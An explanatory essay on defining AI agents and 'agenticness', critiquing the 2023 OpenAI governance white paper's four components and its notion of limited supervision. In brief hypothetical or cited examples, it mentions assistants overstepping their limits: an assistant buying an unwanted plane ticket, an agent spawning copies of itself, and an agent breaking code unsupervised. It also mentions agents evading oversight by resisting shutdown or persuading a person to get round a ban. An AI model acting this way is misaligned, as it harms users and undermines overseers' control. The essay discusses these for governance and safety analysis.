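# Defining agentic AI: adaptable achievement of complex goals with limited supervision

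## What "agent" meant in AI before language models, and what changed

An AI agent is an artificial-intelligence system that acts in an environment to pursue a goal. The environment may be a room, a road, a computer's files or the web. In the past few years, engineers and journalists have begun using the adjective "agentic", mostly for agents that run on language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) and work through long tasks with little human help, such as fixing a bug in a large program or searching a scientific literature and writing up the results. People disagree about which systems count as agentic. One much-quoted answer comes from *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a December 2023 white paper by Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. It treats being agentic as a matter of degree, which depends on how far a system is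 able to "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision".

"Agent" on its own is a much older term. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, traces its use in AI to a 1973 paper about programs called actors. In ordinary English, an agent is either someone who acts or someone who acts for another person with permission, as an estate agent does. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, found both senses behind their colleagues' definitions. They treated the first as more basic, since anyone who acts for another person also acts.

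### The textbook sense

Most students of AI learn the definition of an agent from *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's (1995) textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. It counts as an agent anything that one can view as "perceiving its environment through sensors" and as acting on that environment through effectors. A person does this with eyes and hands, for example, and a robot with cameras and motors. A later edition of the chapter says that a program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets as input, and acts by displaying something on a screen, writing a file or sending packets.

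A percept is what an agent takes in at one moment. The agent's behaviour is a function f : P* → A that maps everything it has perceived so far to its next action, where P* is the set of all possible percept sequences and A is the set of actions. In principle, one could write this function as a table with a row for every percept sequence. Russell and Norvig estimate that the table for chess would have about 35^100 entries, so designers write compact programs that produce the same actions.

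Hardly anything falls outside this definition. A thermostat is an agent because it senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off. Roli's lecture slides *Intelligent agents*, which follow the textbook, list it alongside humans and robots. Another textbook, Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence*, lists agents ranging from worms and thermostats to companies and countries.

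Russell and Norvig made the definition this broad deliberately. They gave a clock as an example of a "degenerate" agent, one that moves its hands without perceiving anything. In the later edition of *Intelligent Agents* they used a pocket calculator, which one could view as choosing to display a 4 after someone keys in 2 + 2, though they granted that this analysis would hardly help anyone understand the calculator. They meant the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and explicitly not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents. The breadth does no harm for their purpose, which is to teach students to design good agents. Students need a way to tell good agents from bad ones, so the book defines a rational agent as one that picks whatever action it can expect to score best on a performance measure that an outside observer has set.

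The chapter also gives two senses of "autonomous" that were later confused. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its behaviour is determined by its own experience rather than by knowledge its designer built in. Their example of an animal with little autonomy is the dung beetle, which fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If someone takes the ball away en route, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. In a footnote, they concede that "autonomous" has also come to mean roughly "not under the immediate control of a human", as in "autonomous land vehicle". A thermostat is autonomous only in the footnote's sense. Most later writing on AI agents, including the 2023 definition with its "limited direct supervision", is closer to the footnote.

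### Narrower definitions from the 1990s

The textbook deliberately gives no test for separating agents from ordinary programs, but Franklin and Graesser wanted one. They objected that if "environment" means whatever supplies input and receives output, then every program is an agent. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment and that senses and acts on it over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, so that its actions affect what it senses later. The agenda can count as the system's own even if a designer put it there.

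The requirements of feedback and continuity rule out most ordinary programs. A payroll program, for example, reads the hours people worked and prints their pay. It is not an agent because its output would not normally change what it reads next month, and because it runs once and then, as Franklin and Graesser put it, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. The usual spell checker fails for the same reasons, but one that monitored typing and corrected mistakes as they happened might qualify. Whether something is an agent also depends on its surroundings, so a robot whose only sensor is a camera stops being an agent in a dark room.

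A thermostat still counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition, because it runs continuously, has a goal that its designer gave it, and switches on heat that changes the temperature it senses next. They accepted this ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes") and admitted that their class of agents was probably too large to be useful. They proposed adding properties, such as learning, mobility or communication with other agents, and naming the narrower classes that result.

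A year earlier, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, had sorted the existing usage into a weak and a strong notion of agency. Under the weak notion an agent is a computer system with four properties:

- autonomy, meaning that it operates without the direct intervention of humans or others and has some control over its own actions and internal state;
- social ability, meaning that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people, through some kind of communication language;
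- reactivity, meaning that it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness, meaning that it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does more than respond.

A thermostat lacks at least one of the four properties, social ability, but that seems the wrong reason to say it isn't an agent. Franklin and Graesser wondered what the four properties would imply for a payroll program with a graphical interface and a very primitive communication language.

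In the strong notion, researchers also describe or build the system using concepts normally applied to people, namely knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Such descriptions are easy to apply, even to simple devices. Wooldridge and Jennings quote the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes somebody wants it to. Shoham added that this description gains us nothing, because we have a simpler, mechanical account of the switch. His argument rules out the light switch, but it also makes agency depend partly on how well the observer understands the machine.

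By then agents had attracted commercial interest, and Wooldridge and Jennings cite a forecast by the consultancy Ovum that agent technology would be a $3.5 billion business by 2000. They also report a remark by Carl Hewitt, who co-wrote the 1973 paper on actors, that the question of what an agent is embarrasses agent researchers just as the question of what intelligence is embarrasses everyone else in AI. Wooldridge and Jennings were not very worried about the disagreement, because they thought people could build useful things without sharing a definition. But they warned that unless researchers discussed the matter, "agent" might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse.

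Bent argues that this has happened, and cites two papers from one prominent AI conference, both with "agent" in the title. In one, the agents are language models connected in a hierarchy to make medical decisions. In the other, they are programs that learn by trial and error to play hide and seek and to find treasure. The methods have almost nothing in common. Two papers are a small sample, but the 1990s definitions above already differed from one another, and language models have since led many more people to use the word.

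### How a language model comes to act

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers train it on enormous quantities of writing, repeatedly adjusting it to get better at predicting what comes next, and then train it further to follow instructions. Internally, it works with tokens, which are entries in its vocabulary. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's programming agent Codex, that software first translates the incoming text, called the prompt, into a sequence of whole numbers that each stand for a token. The model produces new numbers, and software turns these back into text.

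A language model produces only text, so it can describe how to delete a file but cannot delete the file itself. Developers use tool calls to turn its text into action. They include in the prompt a list of operations, such as searching the web or running a command, with instructions for requesting each one. The model can then produce, instead of an ordinary answer, a short request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies the details. *How tool use works*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for Claude, states that the model never runs anything on its own. Other software reads the request, carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

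That other software is the scaffold, which Bolin calls the harness. It gives the model tools, instructions and some form of memory. Its central part is a short program called the agent loop, which Bolin places at the core of every AI agent. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model. If the model's output contains a tool call, the scaffold executes the call, appends the result to the prompt and sends the extended prompt to the model again. If the output is a message without a tool call, the loop ends and control returns to the user. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for Claude Code, its programming agent.

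Suppose a user asks for the 1990s paper that proposed a test for telling software agents from ordinary programs, and wants a one-page summary of it saved to a file. The scaffold provides tools for searching the web, opening a document and saving a file.

The scaffold combines its standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request into a prompt. The model first outputs a tool call, a search for something like "difference between software agent and program". The scaffold runs the search, appends the results to the prompt and queries the model again. The model then outputs a call to open the top result, the article by Bent, and the scaffold fetches the text and appends it. That article is from 2025, so it can't be the one the user wants, but its reference list includes the title of Franklin and Graesser's paper. The model outputs a search for that title, the scaffold runs it,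 and the model then outputs a call to open the paper. With the full text in the prompt, the model writes a summary inside a call to the file-saving tool. The scaffold saves the file, and the model tells the user where to find it. The loop stops because this last output contains no tool call.

The user typed one request, and the scaffold made five tool calls. The revised search matters most here because no programmer wrote a rule for what to do when the first paper is too recent, and the user did not step in. The model wrote the new query from a prompt that by then contained the reference it needed.

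The model retains nothing between queries, so the scaffold resends the earlier material each time with the new result added at the end, and the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, a maximum number of tokens it can handle in one query. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in response to a single request and so use up the window. Once the history passes a certain length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

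### Where the older definitions run out

Wooldridge and Jennings opened their 1995 survey with scenes from an imagined future. In one, a digital assistant comes across an unfamiliar piece of research and obtains the technical report before its owner asks for it. Apart from the assistant's initiative, the example above is much the same task, and the definitions of that period fit the example well.

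The textbook definition fits a language model in a loop almost exactly. The growing prompt holds the history of what the system has perceived, and the model maps that history to the next action, roughly as f : P* → A describes. But the same formula also describes a pocket calculator and a chatbot that answers one question and stops. Franklin and Graesser's feedback requirement is more useful because it separates a chatbot's single answer, which resembles the payroll program's output, from a search query inside a loop, which determines what text arrives next. Their test still puts the literature search in the same class as the thermostat, and it does not distinguish a loop that finishes after five tool calls from one that goes on for hundreds. The four properties of the weak notion are similarly limited because a system either has them or lacks them, and a modest program from 1995 could have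 all four.

People now mostly want to describe a difference of degree. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls AI agents systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight, and states that they became increasingly capable and reliable over the previous year. If a thermostat was already an agent, the word "agent" doesn't help us say what changed. The later edition of the textbook's *Intelligent Agents* has some of the necessary material. It places AI at the interesting end of a spectrum of artefacts, where the machines have considerable computing power and their tasks require nontrivial decisions. But its definition of an agent includes none of this, so it treats a system that can carry out a long, varied task unattended no differently from a clock. The 2023 definition and its competitors are attempts to put that difference into words.

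## The 2023 definition and its four components

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* is mainly about who should do what to keep AI agents safe, and who should answer for the damage when one goes wrong. Yonadav Shavit, Sandhini Agarwal and Miles Brundage led the writing, and thirteen colleagues contributed. Its definition of agentic AI takes up about a page.

In their main example of such damage, a user who does not live in Japan tells an AI assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The company that trained the model could have made it more reliable. The company that built the assistant around the model could have required the user's approval for purchases. The user could have refused to let an unreliable system spend money, and the airline could have required a human to confirm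 the booking. Shavit (2024), in his talk *Practices for Governing Agentic Systems*, worried that when everyone could have acted differently, perhaps no one in particular feels responsible.

Shavit and colleagues therefore want developers, deployers and users to agree in advance on baseline practices for each group, so that after an accident people can check who departed from them. The paper offers seven initial practices, including testing a system on its task before relying on it, requiring human approval for risky actions, and making sure someone can always switch the system off. Alongside the paper, Shavit and colleagues announced OpenAI grants of $10,000 to $100,000 each for research on the effects of agentic systems and how to make them safe.

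This purpose helps to explain why the definition makes being agentic a matter of degree. Shavit told his audience that the problems he was describing grow in proportion to how agentic a system is, and the white paper likewise expects more agentic systems to need additional precautions.

### The wording and its parts

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* defines agenticness as a degree, namely how far a system is able to "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". Shavit admitted that the word is a mouthful and said that many lawyers prefer "agency". The paper calls systems with a high degree of agenticness "agentic AI systems", following Chan and colleagues, who had published their own list of characteristics earlier in 2023. It doesn't specify how high the degree must be. Its authors concluded that no clear line separates "agents" from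 systems like GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

Other writers have since used the same noun differently. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) use it for the degree to which a system shows the characteristics people commonly associate with agents. They group these characteristics under five headings. One heading, temporal coherence (staying consistent in memory, context and intent), matches none of the four components of the 2023 definition.

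Shavit and colleagues illustrate each of the four components by comparing a system that has more of it with one that has less.

**Goal complexity** covers how hard the system's goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system could achieve. The goal may include targets for reliability, speed and safety. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about programming and law has greater goal complexity than a text classifier that can only label the same questions as programming or law.

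**Environmental complexity** concerns the settings in which the system can achieve its goal. A setting is more complex if it spans several domains, involves several stakeholders, or requires work over a long period or several external tools. For example, a system that plays any board game expertly has greater environmental complexity than one that plays only chess, because it can succeed in far more environments.

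**Adaptability** is how well a system copes with novel or unexpected circumstances. For example, an automated customer-service system that follows fixed rules is less adaptable than human representatives, who can handle requests that nobody foresaw.

**Independent execution** is the extent to which a system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car capable of level 3 driving has more independent execution than a traditional car. The Society of Automotive Engineers' scale runs from level 0, where a human does all the driving, to level 5, where the car never needs a driver. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, explain that a level 3 car can do all the driving in some conditions, provided that a person stays ready to take over. The car therefore still needs human supervision, and how much supervision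 counts as "limited" is a separate question.

The agent in the earlier example, which found and summarised a 1990s paper, shows each of the four components to a limited degree. The goal is not very complex, since a competent human could do the job in an hour or two. The environment is the open web plus some tools. The agent showed some adaptability when it revised its search, and nobody intervened between the request and the finished file. Much of this comes from the scaffold. Shavit and colleagues note that developers were already adding tools to language models to raise their scores, and they say that code execution helps with independent execution and web browsing helps with adaptability.

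Unlike its predecessors, the definition also separates the thermostat from the literature search, provided that a high score on one component cannot make up for low scores on the rest. A thermostat can run unsupervised for years, but it has almost none of the other three components.

Other simple devices, such as pocket calculators, are harder to classify. Finding the square root of a six-digit number to several decimal places is hard for most people, so a calculator has a fairly complex goal if human difficulty is the standard. Legg and Hutter (2007) made a similar point about intelligence tests in *Universal Intelligence*, a paper on how to measure machine intelligence, noting that people once regarded numerical computation as a hallmark of human intelligence, though it is trivial for a machine. A calculator achieves only a tiny range of goals, which could count against calling it agentic,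 but the white paper gives no guidance on how to weigh range against difficulty.

A clock keeps time as well on a crowded trading floor as in an empty room, so on a literal reading it achieves its goal in very complex environments. The definition must be meant to count only complexity that the system has to deal with in order to succeed. Legg and Hutter also distinguished complexity from difficulty. They imagined an environment with an intricate structure that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, and proposed that a problem is difficult if the simplest good solution to it is complex. By that standard, keeping time is no harder for the clock on the trading floor than in the empty room.

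### "Pursue" and "achieve"

The definition uses the verb "achieve", but the paper uses "pursue" elsewhere. In the abstract, Shavit and colleagues describe agentic AI systems as ones that can "pursue complex goals with limited direct supervision". In the introduction, they write that the systems "adaptably pursue complex goals using reasoning". Neither description mentions environments, and the definition does not mention reasoning.

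The difference between "pursue" and "achieve" matters. Shavit showed his audience the output of a language-model agent whose goal was to optimise its own code. The agent produced the thought that it needed to create a new agent for this, and started one with the same instructions. The new agent did the same, and so on. The system arguably pursued its goal tirelessly, but it achieved nothing, and Shavit took this as a sign that the systems of the time were not particularly good at being agentic.

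The word "achieve" works for that system, but it fits the cheesecake story badly. The assistant that bought the plane ticket failed to achieve what its user wanted, so it counts as less agentic, even though the practices are meant for systems like it. The best defence of "achieve" is that a system has to achieve a good deal before people trust it with a credit card, and so before its failures can do much harm. Discussing companies racing to adopt agents, Shavit and colleagues worry about systems that succeed at a task on average but go wrong in rare, important cases.

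### A description that can disagree with the definition

Just before the definition, Shavit and colleagues describe agentic AI systems differently, as systems whose actions "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time" without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. Some readers have taken this to be the paper's definition. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote it, rather than the sentence about agenticness, when they compare seven accounts of what an AI agent is.

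This description requires duration, consistency and unscripted behaviour. It doesn't address supervision or the complexity of the goals and environments, so a system can satisfy it while having little agenticness. For example, a greenhouse controller could learn by trial and error when to open the vents, and keep the temperature steady for ten years. It would meet all three requirements, even though its goal and environment are simple.

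Conversely, a system can do well on all four components without operating for an extended period. Suppose a payment network breaks down in a way nobody has seen before, and a system traces the fault through the software of several banks and repairs it in twenty seconds without asking anyone. The short duration wouldn't prevent it from doing well on all four, since long time horizons are only one of several things that can make an environment complex.

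In a footnote, Shavit and colleagues count Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that defeated Garry Kasparov, among "earlier generations of agentic AI systems". Deep Blue fits the description well enough, because its moves served the goal of winning throughout the game and its programmers had not specified each one in advance. It fits the definition less well. Beating the world champion is hard for a human, and Deep Blue chose its own moves, but the paper uses a system that plays only chess as its example of low environmental complexity. On adaptability, Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. If an agentic AI system is one with a high degree of agenticness, it is not obvious that Deep Blue was one.

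The 2023 definition suits the paper's purpose better because several of the seven practices regulate supervision. The description, however, more clearly distinguishes a system that works out what to do from one that follows a script. Adaptability partly captures this distinction, but it concerns how well a system copes with surprises, and a system in a predictable setting may never meet one.

### What the authors leave out

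The popular idea of an AI agent comes from films. Shavit and colleagues mention Samantha, the operating system in *Her*, and HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Both characters carry out tasks for people, but they also seem to have inner lives and desires of their own, which Shavit and colleagues are careful to exclude from the definition.

Shavit and colleagues distinguish agenticness from consciousness, self-motivation, and moral patienthood, which is the status of a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. The systems they have in mind pursue human-defined goals in human-determined environments, often alongside human teammates. By contrast, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reserve their highest level of goal complexity for systems that can generate their own goals without limit. Shavit and colleagues do assume that one can model an agentic system as having goals,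 and they count a user's instructions as a goal. Whether that assumption is safe is a large, separate question.

The definition also does not require a body or a human-like appearance or manner, although the authors grant that seeming human may make people perceive a system as more agentic. Many digital systems have more agenticness than most robots, though physical consequences, as with a driverless car, can raise the stakes.

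These exclusions are mostly a strength. Nobody knows how to test a program for consciousness, and a company should be able to decide whether its purchasing assistant needs a spending limit without such a test. But one other exclusion on the list is much harder to reconcile with the wording of the definition.

### Performance, generality and intelligence

Shavit and colleagues state that agenticness is "conceptually distinct" from both a system's performance on a given task and the generality of its capabilities, though improvements in either may "unlock" the ability to act as an agent. They cite *Levels of AGI*, a framework by Morris and colleagues for classifying progress towards AI that can do most of what humans do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes that framework as separating performance (depth) from generality (breadth), with autonomy as a third axis.

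Agenticness is only partly separate from performance and generality. A program may be the best in the world at spotting tumours in scans and still have very little agenticness, because all it does is return a label. But a system can't have much agenticness without performing well, because the definition covers only what it can *achieve*, and a goal may include targets for reliability and speed. Nor can it do well on every part of goal complexity without being general, because that component includes "how wide of a range of goals" the system could achieve. That phrase describes nearly the same thing as Morris and colleagues' account of generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote: "the range of tasks for which an AI system reaches a target performance threshold".

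So performance and generality are part of agenticness as well as conditions that enable it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the difficulty by treating generality and goal complexity as separate dimensions. They explain goal complexity in terms of subgoals, number of steps and trade-offs.

Because the 2023 definition includes both performance and generality, agenticness may seem similar to intelligence. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any machine. They looked for features shared by informal definitions of human intelligence from psychologists and other experts, and concluded that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The 2023 definition differs from theirs mainly by including limited supervision.

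To express their sentence mathematically, Legg and Hutter model an agent and its environment as taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number showing how good the agent's current situation is, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two 50-cent coins and a player guesses how many will land heads. The guess is the action and the fallen coins are the observation. A correct guess earns the player both coins, a reward of one dollar, and a wrong guess earns nothing. Guessing "one" every time is best with fair coins, but if the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

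They then define the universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek letter upsilon, as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

The terms work as follows.

- π is the agent, understood as a rule that takes the history so far and produces the next action. This is the textbook's function f : P* → A, except that the choice may involve chance.
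- μ is one environment, including the rule by which it hands out rewards. E is the set of all environments whose behaviour a computer could in principle calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. It lies between 0 and 1 and stands for "ability to achieve".
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some fixed reference computer.
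- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every additional bit of complexity halves it, so an environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one millionth.
- Σ means that one multiplies weight by expected reward for each environment and adds up the results.

Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments so that agents score higher, on average, if they follow Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. They acknowledge that no one can compute K exactly, so practical tests can only approximate the measure.

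Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence. Its expected reward is very high in the environment that represents chess, but that environment has a small weight, and Deep Blue's reward is low in nearly all the others. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. The program takes the action with the best record nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. It has more universal intelligence than Deep Blue because it can exploit at least some regularity in a great many environments.

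Most of the 2023 definition corresponds to parts of this formula. "Achieve" corresponds to V, and goals and environments both correspond to μ. Adaptability needs no separate term because the agent is not given the identity of its environment, so it can do well across many environments only by learning from what it observes.

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence gives the most weight to simple environments, while the 2023 definition gives credit for complex ones. A system that excels at a few very complex jobs could therefore have a good deal of agenticness but very little universal intelligence.

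The larger difference is supervision. Legg and Hutter's agent always acts alone, so the amount of help it needs never varies. A human helper could be included only as part of the environment, and an agent that needed constant hints to collect its reward would then score the same as one that collected it unaided. Under the 2023 definition, the unaided agent is more agentic. Supervision is arguably the main thing the definition adds to a familiar idea of intelligence, and it is the right addition for a paper on accountability. Suppose a company uses the same capable model in two departments. In legal, a lawyer reads every sentence before anything happens, while in purchasing, the model places orders overnight. Few people would call the purchasing system more intelligent, but it could buy a plane ticket to Japan without anyone checking the order first.

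### Where goals and environments overlap

Legg and Hutter's formula has no separate symbol for the goal. The goal is implicit in the environment, which determines what behaviour is rewarded, so changing the goal means changing the environment. Shavit and colleagues list goals and environments separately, but their board-game example shows how hard it can be to distinguish them.

Shavit and colleagues compare a chess program with a universal board-game player to illustrate environmental complexity. They treat both systems as having one goal, to play expertly, which the universal player can achieve in more environments. But winning at chess, Go and draughts are also three different goals. Described that way, the universal player can achieve a wider range of goals, and the example belongs under goal complexity. Nothing about the two systems favours either description. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel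 instead use mastery of board games to illustrate a level of generality, a property that Shavit and colleagues distinguish from agenticness.

In other cases, one can tell goal complexity from environmental complexity. Delivering a parcel across a busy city is the same goal as delivering it across an empty warehouse, but in a different environment. Correcting a spelling mistake in a large program and redesigning how that program handles payments are different goals in the same environment. The distinction is therefore sound, although not every improvement can be assigned to just one of the two components.

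Reliability also appears under two components. It is a possible target under goal complexity, and independent execution covers how far the system can "reliably" achieve its goals. Adaptability overlaps with environmental complexity, because a system that can handle surprises can usually work in more environments. These overlaps are harmless in a checklist of things to consider, but they matter when someone adds up the scores, because upgrading a system from chess to all board games could then count twice.

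### From four components to one degree

The 2023 definition refers to a single degree to which a system can adaptably achieve complex goals with limited supervision. Shavit and colleagues then split that degree into four components but give no rule for combining them.

Suppose an evaluator scores two systems from 0 to 4 on each component. System A is a research assistant that answers difficult questions in several fields, but a person has to approve nearly every step. System B does one simple job, such as cleaning airport floors, and runs for weeks without supervision.

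| Component | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal complexity | 4 | 1 |
| Environmental complexity | 3 | 3 |
| Adaptability | 3 | 2 |
| Independent execution | 1 | 4 |
| Total with equal weights | 11 | 10 |
| Total with independent execution counted twice | 12 | 14 |

With equal weights, A is more agentic, by 11 to 10. Someone who worries mainly about unsupervised systems might count independent execution double, which puts B ahead by 14 to 12. If independent execution has weight *w* and the other components have weight 1, A scores 10 + *w* and B scores 6 + 4*w*, so they tie when *w* is four thirds. B leads at any higher weight, and nothing in the white paper shows that such a weight is wrong.

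One can rank some pairs of systems without weighting the components. A system C with scores of 4, 4, 3 and 4 is more agentic than both A and B, because it scores at least as high as each of them on every component and higher on some. But when each of two systems scores higher than the other on some component, one cannot tell from the scores alone which is more agentic.

Such pairs are common in practice. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four real systems on four dimensions of their own: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo driverless car scored 4, 4, 4 and 2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, scored 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it had tools. The car scored higher on autonomy and efficacy, and the model scored higher on generality. ChatGPT-3.5 scored 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the Go program AlphaGo scored 3, 1, 2 and 1.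 Without weighting the dimensions, one can rank only three of the six possible pairs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw a separate profile for each system and don't combine the scores.

Adding the component scores may be the wrong way to combine them. The definition describes achieving complex goals in complex environments, adaptably and with little supervision, all at once. That suggests a zero on any component should make the total zero, as it would if the scores were multiplied. The thermostat would then score zero despite running unsupervised for years. But Shavit said in his talk that a system becomes more agentic as any single component increases. This is always true of a sum, but in a product, raising one score changes nothing if another is zero.

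Scoring the components separately can also hide whether a system shows them all at once. Suppose a system writes excellent legal briefs if a lawyer checks every paragraph, and also sorts incoming mail all night on its own. An evaluator who scored its best performance on each component would give it full marks for goal complexity because of the briefs and for independent execution because of the mail, even though it cannot do anything complex without supervision. The sentence that defines agenticness avoids this error because it combines the components.

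The same problem arises with everyday adjectives such as "healthy", which D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023) discuss in *Multidimensional Adjectives*. If Bill has stronger muscles and bones and Suzy has a stronger heart, who is healthier overall depends on how these are combined, and acceptable rules for combining them will often disagree. Some philosophers conclude that in such cases neither person is at least as healthy as the other. D'Ambrosio and Hedden lean towards the view that one of them is, but that it is indeterminate which. On either view, no amount of further testing will reveal whether A or B is more agentic.

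A related obstacle is that the components may not share the same kind of scale. We can count the hours a system runs without help, but we may be able to say only that one system adapts better than another, not by how much. *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* draws on a theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya which shows that, for such mixed scales, seemingly plausible requirements on a combining rule contradict one another. The table's scoring from 0 to 4 does not address this difficulty, since it is based on the assumption that a point is worth the same everywhere.

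Legg and Hutter called the weighting of performance in different areas a fundamental problem. They picked weights and defended them, but the weights became the most disputed part of their measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link they made between intelligence and decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights.

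A deeper fault is that the complexity of an environment depends on the reference computer, since a program that is short on one machine may be long on another. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that this choice can almost entirely determine an agent's score, although Legg and Hutter had thought it would matter little for reasonable machines. For any behaviour a computer could carry out, there is an environment that permanently stops rewarding any agent that departs from that behaviour. On a suitably chosen reference computer, this environment has a very short program and so carries most of the weight. The chosen behaviour then scores close to the maximum, even if it is to do nothing. Leike and Hutter regard such reference computers as unnatural, but report that nobody has found a satisfactory way to identify natural ones. If a fully mathematical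 definition is this sensitive to its weights, an informal one with four overlapping components is unlikely to do better.

Shavit and colleagues would probably reply that they never needed a ranking. In a footnote to the definition, they acknowledge that people define agenticness, agents and agency differently for different purposes, and judge that many or all of their practices apply under many of these definitions. That reply is fair within limits, since both A and B should have an off switch regardless of which is more agentic.

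The reply works less well for the claim that precautions should increase with agenticness, because that claim requires an overall amount of agenticness. Shavit and colleagues could restate it one component at a time, and some of their arguments already work that way. They warn that an agent becomes harder to shut down as its sequences of actions become more complex, for instance when it has sent two of the five invitations to a meeting. They also warn that an agent might be resourceful enough to get round a ban by emailing a person and persuading them to do the forbidden thing. Neither argument requires a total. But they also hope that their practices will inform regulation, court decisions and insurance contracts. An insurer that charged more for more agentic systems would have to decide whether A or B should have the higher premium, and the 2023 definition provides no way to decide.

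## What counts as limited direct supervision

Shavit and colleagues never explain what they mean by "limited direct supervision", which could refer to needed supervision, actual supervision, or required approval. Needed supervision is how much human help a system must have to succeed. Actual supervision is how much attention people give the system in a particular deployment. Required approval is how much the system is not permitted to do until somebody agrees.

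The three usually go together, because people tend to watch and restrict the systems they expect to fail. But they can vary independently. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug and sets it to request approval for every command. The agent issues forty commands to read files, edit them and run tests. The developer approves them all, and the repaired program works. She then restores the old version, turns approvals off and gives the agent the same task. It repairs the program again with the same forty commands.

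The agent's capability is the same in both runs. Its needed supervision is also the same, because the forty approvals made no difference to the result, so by that measure the agent is equally agentic in both. Measured by required approval, the agent is more agentic in the second run, because the number of commands the developer must approve drops from forty to none. Actual supervision depends on what the developer did. If she studied each command before approving it, she supervised the first run closely. If she clicked "approve" while answering her email, she hardly supervised it at all. She might even have supervised the second run more, by watching every command and being ready to stop the agent.

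The wording of the 2023 definition favours counting the supervision a system needs rather than the supervision it receives. The definition concerns what a system "can" achieve, and it describes independent execution as the extent to which the system can do so "reliably". A system that can work with limited supervision still has that ability when it is closely supervised.

The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. With approvals on, the agent stops at its first command and waits, so it repairs nothing on its own. If the approval setting is part of the system, the system in the first run needs a person, and turning the setting off makes it more agentic even if "supervision" means the supervision a system needs. Shavit and colleagues give this view some support. They say that scaffolds raise agenticness by adding tools, and they warn that limiting an agent's actions reduces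 its "capabilities and utility". Still, it seems more useful to treat the setting as part of the deployment. Otherwise anyone could change a system's agenticness by switching approvals on or off, and the term would no longer indicate how well the system works alone.

### Systems that fail when nobody is watching

A decade before the white paper, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, who study how people work with machines, drew a similar distinction in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013). They separate self-sufficiency, a machine's capability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. NASA was unwilling to use all the self-sufficiency of its early Mars rovers. A mistake would have been very expensive, so a large team of engineers micromanaged them. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite error, giving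 a machine more freedom than its capabilities justify, over-trust.

A system that fails while nobody is watching it is over-trusted. Suppose the coding agent runs all night without approvals and by morning has broken several working features. The lack of supervision doesn't make it more agentic, because under the 2023 definition limited supervision counts only where the system succeeds. The agent may still be the most dangerous one in the company, so anyone looking for risky deployments has to check permissions as well as agenticness.

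Most systems succeed only some of the time without supervision, so how much they need depends on the standard of success, which the white paper doesn't set. Suppose an agent fixes 70 bugs out of 100 by itself, and 95 when a developer reviews its plan first. It needs no supervision if 70 per cent is good enough, but it needs a plan review if the company requires 95.

### What "direct" leaves out

The definition refers to "limited direct supervision", but the white paper describes independent execution with the phrase "limited human intervention or supervision". The second phrase omits "direct" and adds "human", which matters for logs and automatic monitors, two common substitutes for approval.

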